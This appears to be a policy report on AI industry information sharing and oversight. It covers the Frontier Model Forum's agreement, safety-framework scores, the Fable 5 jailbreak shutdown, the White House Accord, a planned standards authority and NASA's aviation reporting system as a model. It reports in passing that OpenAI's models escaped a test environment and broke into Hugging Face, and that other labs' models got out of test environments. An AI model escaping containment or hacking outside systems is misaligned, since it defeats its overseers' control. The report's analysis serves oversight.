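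In principle, any company that meets the criteria can join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. The company must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. The technical requirement is less strict than it sounds, because a "frontier" model only has to outperform every model that has been in wide use for 12 months or more. A developer most of a year behind the leaders could qualify. The safety and funding requirements probably exclude more companies than the technical one.

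### What members share

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work with the members' lawyers and technical experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to bypass its safeguards, and the poisoning of training data.
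- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A member might share the identity of an attacker or the technical traces of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

None of the agreement's three categories is specifically for incidents. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, their hacking ability was plainly a capability of concern, but the failure of the test environment doesn't fit any of the categories well. SAFE's draft would cover that failure directly.

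Only member companies may receive information shared under the agreement. Before the agreement, the Forum's staff had tried a safer form of information-sharing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the staff notified researchers in similar jobs at the other companies.

The Forum says much less about how its staff handle confidential submissions. It says it has protocols, policies and a secure technical system that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It does not explain whether staff read each submission, remove the author's name and choose the recipients, or only run the system through which companies write to one another. In the first case, the Forum would be a trusted intermediary. But removing names would do little to hide the source in such a small group, because every reader would know that the report came from one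 of five other companies, and the technical details would often show which one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve either research or an attack. The examples do not include a company warning its rivals about a dangerous capability, the category of report that could reveal the most about an unreleased model.

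### What outsiders can check

The table shows what the public can learn from the Forum's announcement, its progress update and its May 2026 brief on information sharing.

| Question | What the Forum discloses |
|---|---|
| What may members share? | Three categories, with examples |
| Must they share anything, and by when? | Sharing is voluntary, with no stated deadline |
| Who receives it? | Member companies, with no detail on which staff or whether all six see everything |
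| What may recipients do with it? | Nine permitted uses |
| How long may they keep it? | Nothing |
| How many reports have members filed? | Nothing |
| Who investigates a breach, and what follows? | Nothing |
| What is the text of the contract? | Not included |

The rules on use are the best part of the agreement. They settle the earlier question of whether a company may train its models on a rival's jailbreaks. A company may do so, including by generating synthetic training data, if the purpose is to close a known safety gap. The three documents don't explain how anyone would check that purpose.

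The Forum describes the contract as voluntary and says that it "enables" companies to share, so a member that reads what others share without contributing anything apparently breaks no rule. The binding terms probably cover confidentiality and how members may use the information. The contract may well name an investigator and set penalties for misuse, in which case the six members can enforce those terms among themselves. Outsiders cannot tell what a breach would lead to, so for them the contract works only as a published principle.

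Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify than keeping the reports secret. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing who hears an appeal against suspension, for example. RH-ISAC publishes its data-handling policy, and OpenSSF and OSERA publish the agreements their members sign.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority, usually because the law requires it, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, and the developer's own technical, legal and security teams normally lead it.

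Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get a model's help in attacking a hospital. Within hours, the response team needs the attacker's account details, the full logs and the authority to cut off access. A regulator needs a reliable account of what happened by a fixed date, whether or not the company wants to give one. Other developers need the jailbreak itself to test on their own models, but not the hospital's name.

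A single set of rules would fail at least one of these groups. Confidentiality strict enough for rivals to exchange jailbreaks would keep information from the regulator, and a legal duty to report everything would discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Deadlines also conflict. The Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes a finished analysis of the causes. SAFE's draft therefore calls for a quick first report and a later update.

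The distinction is sound, but the way the Forum applies it also suits its members. Most near misses would stay in the voluntary channel, where companies choose what to file and no outsider sees it. The Forum wants the companies that must report incidents to help define them. These companies know the technology best, but they have a reason to keep the definition narrow. The Forum's comparison mentions victims only under response, which the developer leads. In a case like the Medicare breach, the developer would decide when to tell the Australian government, unless some other law applied.

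### Promises in companies' safety frameworks

Companies could also publicly promise to share information with their peers. A natural place to do so is a safety framework, the policy in which a developer explains how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. On the criterion for sharing information with industry peers and governments, seven of the 12 scored 25% or less. The table gives five of the scores.

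| Company | Score | What the framework promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | To tell the US government when a model needs more than baseline protection, and to share potential weapons-related capabilities with bodies such as the Forum |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | To share threat intelligence with industry partners, and more detail with its government |
| Amazon | 75% | To share threat patterns and countermeasures through the Forum |
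| Google DeepMind | 50% | To share listed types of information with vaguely described recipients |
| OpenAI | 10% | To work with government and industry, without specifying what it would share |

The high scores partly reflect promises to governments, so they overstate what companies promise one another. The evaluators disclose that their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

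The scores measure what the companies' frameworks say, not what the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same agreement at the Forum, yet their scores are 80 points apart. A framework is therefore a poor guide to how much a company shares, though it gives a fair idea of what outsiders could hold the company to. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework said "we will send every universal jailbreak to the Forum within a week", the state might be able to enforce that commitment even while the Forum's agreement stays private.

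The same law gives a company's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". xAI had already made that change in several places in August 2025, so Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for information sharing. Several companies had published fuller frameworks by mid-2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

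### Model copying and the Fable 5 shutdown

In 2026, members used the Forum to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were sharing information about distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part.

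Sharing information about distillation is the clearest public evidence that the channel works, but it is an easy case because the company that reports is the victim, as with ordinary threat intelligence. US officials estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year. Even so, people familiar with the effort said that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies shared, a fear that the Forum's legal work had evidently not removed.

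The second episode involved a jailbreak, the first example in the agreement's first category. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers then used a series of prompts to get information from it that could help with cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

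Accounts differ on what happened in the hours before the shutdown. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without giving details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused officials' request to fix the problem or remove the model.

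Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but press accounts do not establish whether Amazon also reported the jailbreak there. If it didn't, a member bypassed the agreement for the kind of finding it was written to cover. That would still be weak evidence against the agreement. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and a sharing agreement shouldn't stop a company from answering. Amazon, a competitor of Anthropic, is also its largest investor and main cloud provider, so it had other ways to reach the company.

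The episode shows that the companies and the government had no common way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic called this one narrow, but officials treated it as a national security threat. Afterwards, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it had been working on with partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

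The first score depends on when the reviewer assesses the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but today it would rate zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. A narrow jailbreak can still be serious, for example if it exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software. Calling the jailbreak narrow would therefore not have ended the argument about Fable 5, although both sides could at least have said which score they disputed.

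Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Forum proposed its own common scale in November, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. Someone must still apply the scale, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers grade reports about their own models and have a reason to understate the severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting an independent expert hear appeals.

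### Six companies or more

A small group has advantages beyond the lower risk of leaks. The members build similar products, so a jailbreak that one reports may well work on another's model, and the company that receives the report can test it the same day. Each member also has its own secrets in the system, which gives it a reason to protect everyone else's. A coalition of 120 would need a formal duty to share and someone to enforce it, but among six companies reciprocity may be enough, because the other five would notice if one never filed a report and could share less with it.

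But some companies whose weaknesses matter to everyone are outside the Forum. Stelling and colleagues count xAI among the five leaders in AI capabilities, yet it was not among the six members that the Forum named in May 2026. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If the same technique worked on a Forum member's model, all six members could learn of it and repair their systems, but an attacker could still use xAI's. Smaller developers, which have fewer safety staff and would gain most from other companies' findings, are also outside the Forum.

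Outside researchers depend on the channel but cannot see it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some dangerous jailbreaks but require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. A researcher who finds a technique that also works on other companies' models may therefore be unable to warn those companies, and has to hope that the company that received the report will. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum's members to use their channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Eventually, they want an independent clearing house that would accept reports from anyone, notify every affected developer and publish how quickly each one fixes its models.

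The Forum could meet the first request without admitting anyone new. Each year it could publish, to use invented figures, that members had filed 40 reports, 25 of them about jailbreaks, and that the typical warning reached the other members nine days after discovery. This would give attackers nothing to use. An outside reviewer with access to the log could confirm the figures and check a sample of reports for misuse. This seems a better first step than opening the archive to more companies, because it would show whether the system works well enough to justify extending it.

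The Forum plans to extend the agreement, starting with a trial among other frontier developers. Three of its members are also planning a separate standards authority, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Forum has not explained whether companies in the trial would see reports filed before they joined. They should see only reports filed after they join, unless whoever filed an earlier one agrees to share it.

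## The White House pledges and the planned standards authority

The Forum's members promised the White House that they would share safety information long before they had a contract to do so. Seven companies made that promise in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Six companies signed new pledges in September 2026 and agreed in December on dates for carrying them out. Three of the six also plan a body to set industry standards.

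### The 2023 commitments

The 2023 document was three pages long and contained eight commitments on subjects such as testing, information sharing, the protection of model weights and public reporting. The companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues eventually did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the document's own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

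| Company | Score | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
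| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

(These scores average slightly less than the 53.3% that the researchers report, so one of them may be a misprint.)

The scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets the same zero as one that leaves its weights unguarded, which may partly explain why 11 of the 16 scored zero for protecting weights. The scoring could also be generous, since companies that make no audio or images could get full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The study has no before-and-after comparison, so OpenAI might have done all 25 of the things it got credit for without signing the pledges.

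The results on information sharing are the most useful ones here.

| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its members exchanged information about risks there. They credited seven companies with belonging to a forum whose members did, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements that let the Institute test their models.

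Even the figure of seven may overstate how well the companies did. The Forum's sharing contract came three months after the study's cut-off date and 20 months after the first pledge. The pledge may have helped produce the contract, since the companies had promised to establish or join such a forum, and four of them launched the Forum in the same month as the pledge. A published principle can give companies a reason to make a firmer agreement. But without the contract, it would have been hard to show that any company had broken its promise.

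The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. They are also large developers with plenty of staff to write and publish policies, so the gap may not be due to the Forum. The commitments also suited them better. The first version named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as its benchmarks, while some later signatories hardly developed models at all.

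Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be more precise, fit each company's role and let the public verify the results. They suggest, for example, that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they have done.

### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

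The Accord has four levels of oversight. It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table combines the promises quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* with the dates given in Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

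| Level | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
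| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To oversee the controls, receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other dates is also a little odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and its board committee could review compliance without an audit to read. The order may not matter much if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. It matters more that the standards are internal, so each company can decide how demanding its minimum will be.

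The Accord's auditor would test a company's controls, and might check whether its monitoring would notice a model breaking into someone else's server. That check would be worth paying for, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed by then that models had got out of test environments. Most outside evaluations test the model instead, for instance by measuring how much it could help someone make a weapon. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece hostile to the big developers, therefore undersells the audit when it argues that every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight.

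The Accord calls for less information sharing than the 2023 commitments did. None of its four levels requires a company to tell the others about an incident. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could lead to some sharing. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

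### Choosing, paying and hearing from the auditors

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this freedom as a strength in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, because it avoids the problems of government licensing. The four levels don't cover payment, but a company that hires an auditor normally pays the bill. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four levels requires the company to show them to the government, the other signatories or the public.

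This falls well short of independent oversight. The company chooses the auditor by itself, can presumably dismiss it, and decides whether anyone outside reads the findings. An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year also has a reason to be lenient.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which a committee of a listed American company's board also hires the outside auditor and receives its reports. But investors can read the financial auditor's opinion, a regulator inspects the auditor's work, and a company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days. The Accord has no equivalent protections. A duty to announce dismissals would be the easiest to add because it would not require revealing anything about a model, and it would discourage companies from dismissing an auditor for finding too much.

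State law may narrow the choice of auditor. Crowell & Moring report that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. The six companies could agree to hire only auditors that pass it.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no stated penalty for missing a date. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Cato Institute is more hopeful because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a signatory for breaking a public promise.

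FTC enforcement would work for some breaches but not others. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC would have a clear false statement to pursue. But a company that admitted on 2 January that it was running late would have deceived almost no one. A company that promised only to "aim to" hold a board meeting could usually fail to hold one without breaking its promise.

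The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, so he knows what the companies promised. It is unclear how keen he would be to enforce those promises. According to AI Central, he has described the big developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, but the FTC is also investigating how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their models and what they disclose about incidents.

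The dates are still an improvement because they make it possible to show that a signatory is late, which nobody could have done in October. On 1 January, any journalist can ask six companies who their auditor is.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement in which a US-backed organisation would test the most powerful models before release. He suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members, American brokerage firms. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

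OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea of a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan reported at the time. The White House had told them to reach agreement within the industry first.

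The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises the functions under discussion:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- setting guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
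- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group was still debating whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

These functions would fill several gaps in the Accord, which sets no qualifications for auditors and no common minimum standard. But unless outsiders had a real say, the audited companies would decide who was fit to audit them.

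The working group considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for chief executive of the planned standards authority. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing body and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

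Both possible advisers would have conflicts of interest. METR might have to meet qualifications that Barnes had helped to write, and Christiano would be advising on standards for a company whose foundation he helps to run. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because most experts in the field work for or with the developers, but barring the two from the affected decisions would resolve much of the problem. It is less clear who would appoint the chair and whether the founding companies could dismiss a chair who displeased them.

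In early December 2026 the authority was still a plan, and there was no public sign that it had launched. The companies had hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Claims that it formally launched in early October don't fit that timetable. Its enforcement powers were undecided when the plan became public.

Meta looks unlikely to join the planned standards authority. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet he signed the Accord and praised it as a significant step. The two positions are consistent because the Accord leaves Meta in charge of its own controls, while the authority could give three of its competitors a say in them.

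Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the Accord's four levels into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to pay for new teams and audits.

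The same fear applies to the authority, and cost is only part of it. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but 25% of the revenue of one earning $20 million. Fees and audits could be scaled to company size, but a technical standard could be harder to adjust. If the authority required developers to cut off a dangerous user within an hour, Anthropic could do that, but a developer whose model people had already downloaded could not, however much it spent.

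The authority might have a good reason for such a rule, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after finding a flaw in it. That makes it more important for open-model developers to have votes when the authority writes its standards. A voluntary body could not stop them from releasing models, but it could hurt them if governments, insurers or large customers began to insist on its certificate.

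### FINRA's powers and the limits of a contract

FINRA can do much more than withhold a certificate, and most of its power comes from federal securities law. The table compares its main powers with those companies could create by contract.

| Power | FINRA | A voluntary body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join | Binds only companies that sign, and they can leave |
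| Rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most changes | Can give outsiders a vote or a veto, but cannot oblige an agency to review its rules |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony from firms and their staff | Can copy this for its members |
| Fines | Can fine firms and individuals | Can copy this if members agree in advance |
| Bans | Can shut a firm or person out of the industry | Can expel a member, but cannot stop it developing or selling models |
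| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | To an arbitrator, with limited review by the courts |

Inspection is the easiest power to copy. The authority's founders wouldn't need anyone's permission to sign a participation agreement that requires members to hand over logs within ten days, let inspectors interview staff and accept publication of the findings.

Sports leagues fine their teams under similar agreements, but FINRA's fines depend on its power to expel firms, which depends on compulsory membership. In 2021, FINRA fined the brokerage app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. A federal appeals court had held in 2011 that FINRA had no power to sue for unpaid fines. Firms pay mainly because FINRA can otherwise expel them, and an expelled firm can't go on doing business with the public.

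An AI company facing a large fine from a voluntary body could resign instead of paying. A contract can discourage this by requiring, for example, 12 months' notice and a $50 million deposit held by a third party, and by keeping the company liable after it leaves for anything it did as a member. Google could easily afford to lose the deposit, but forfeiting it publicly would be embarrassing. The authority would also have a financial reason to avoid provoking a resignation, because if its three founders shared the costs equally, losing one would remove a third of its income.

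The authority would need a law to impose bans. Members could try to penalize an expelled company by refusing to sell it chips or cloud computing, but competitors who agree to a boycott take a serious antitrust risk. The New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to nonmember brokers in Dallas without giving the brokers a hearing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law and that its duty to regulate its members did not excuse it. The authority would have a weaker defense because, unlike the exchange, it could not cite a securities law.

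Government review also limits what a self-regulator can do to its members. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not make the final decision on who stays in business. If Congress gave an AI authority similar powers, it would have to place that authority under a competent agency, and the government's current AI testing body is not a regulator.

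Congress could encourage membership without requiring it, as it did with FINRA's predecessor. It authorised self-regulation of brokers in 1938 but did not make membership compulsory until 1983. In the meantime, the law let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. For AI, Congress could offer members a safe harbour for the incidents they report, or clarify how antitrust law applies to their safety work. Agencies could prefer members when they buy AI services. Any of these measures would strengthen the authority, but would also make Gomez's question about who writes the rules more pressing.

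Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor during his long fraud, but their inspectors did not uncover it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors and auditors depend heavily on what employees tell them. On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the Accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

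OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

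The public facts don't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator might still send it something that company policy forbids. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, cautious employees will say as little as possible to evaluators if they can't tell which conversations are safe.

Better access to a company's systems would only partly help. In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. An evaluator with that access can read the logs without asking anyone, but may need an engineer to point out which of ten thousand logs matters, or that the monitoring was off that week.

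The law protects some of these conversations. An SEC rule bars companies from obstructing anyone who wants to tell the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, protects certain AI safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR or auditors hired under the Accord.

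The auditor's terms of reference would therefore have to provide the protection. They could let anyone who works on safety answer the auditor's questions within the scope of the audit without a manager's approval. Requests for especially sensitive material, such as model weights or customers' data, could go to a named officer, who would have two working days to release it or give a written reason for refusing. In return, the auditor would have to keep the company's information confidential. Before disciplining an employee over contact with the auditor, the company would have to make its case to someone outside the company who could block the penalty.

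Under terms like these, OpenAI could have cited the clause it believed the researchers had broken, and Korbak could have cited the one allowing him to talk to METR. An outsider would have compared the two clauses before anyone lost a job.

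## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

In the early 1970s, American pilots had good reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, because the Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to hear about them, could also suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have reported to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports. The SAFE draft takes ASRS as a model, although SAFE's reports would come from companies rather than individuals.

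### The FAA's first attempt

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misread an ambiguous procedure. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the mountain. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether the nuclear industry could copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), reports that United warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but there was no accepted way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

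The FAA opened its own reporting programme five months after the crash. Under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in an incident reported it within five days, the FAA would discipline nobody for it, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The protection of confidentiality was much weaker. Reports went to FAA headquarters, and the agency promised anonymity only on written request and as far as the law allowed.

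Pilots filed very few reports with the FAA's programme because they feared incriminating themselves. In August 1975, just over three months after the programme's launch, the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

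NASA took over the reporting system on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976). The table compares the original terms with those in the 1976 and current (2021) versions of the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

| | 1975 | 1976 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | FAA | NASA | NASA |
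| Deadline for protection | 5 days | 5 days, or a short notice in 5 days and a full report in 15 | 10 days |
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Only the person who reports |
| Main exclusions | Accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | The same | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, lack of competence, a violation in the previous five years |

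The waiver hardly changed between 1975 and 1976, so the change of recipient is the likeliest reason that pilots began to report.

The waiver did matter, though. In July 1979, after some controversy, the FAA narrowed it to roughly its present form. By then NASA had received more than 17,000 reports, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979), or about 450 a month. Finlayson and Ims give a total of 32,000 for early 1983, which implies about 350 a month after the change. The totals are rounded, and the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike disrupted flying, so the narrower waiver may explain only part of the fall. But a follow-up study by Finlayson and Newton, *Nuclear Power Safety Reporting System*, found that ASRS staff credited the waiver with about half of their reports.

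### From report to published warning

Suppose a co-pilot climbs 1,000 feet above her assigned altitude, notices the mistake and descends before another aircraft comes near. She fills in a form, online or on paper, to report the mistake. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else who saw a hazard could also file a report. The top of the form, called the identification strip, contains the reporter's name and contact details.

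When someone reports an aviation incident to NASA, two analysts screen the report within five working days. Many of the analysts are experienced pilots or air traffic controllers. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, analysts can issue an alert without identifying the person who reported it.

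An analyst may telephone the person who filed a report to clarify details, but is not allowed to contact the airline or the controller to check the account. The database therefore records what people said happened. Analysts can use it to identify a confusing chart, but they cannot use it to calculate how often pilots misread charts, because reporting is voluntary.

When someone reports an aviation incident, NASA stamps the report's identification strip with the date, returns the strip as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies and the details that identify the aircraft. If a report enters the database, they destroy the original after coding it. In 1976, the FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. Under the current rules, the person who filed the report has to prove that they did, so they decide whether the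 FAA learns that they filed. In 2021, the FAA stated that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

Analysts select some reports for detailed study and add them to a public database. NASA also publishes research and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. That is about one alert for every 280 reports.

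NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can alert whoever is responsible. In 2023, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing markings by promising to paint a larger X on a stretch of pavement that aircraft should not use. It also promised to move the X closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake the area for an active taxiway. Another alert concerned pilots' and controllers' charts that gave different directions for a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. The FAA promised to correct the charts.

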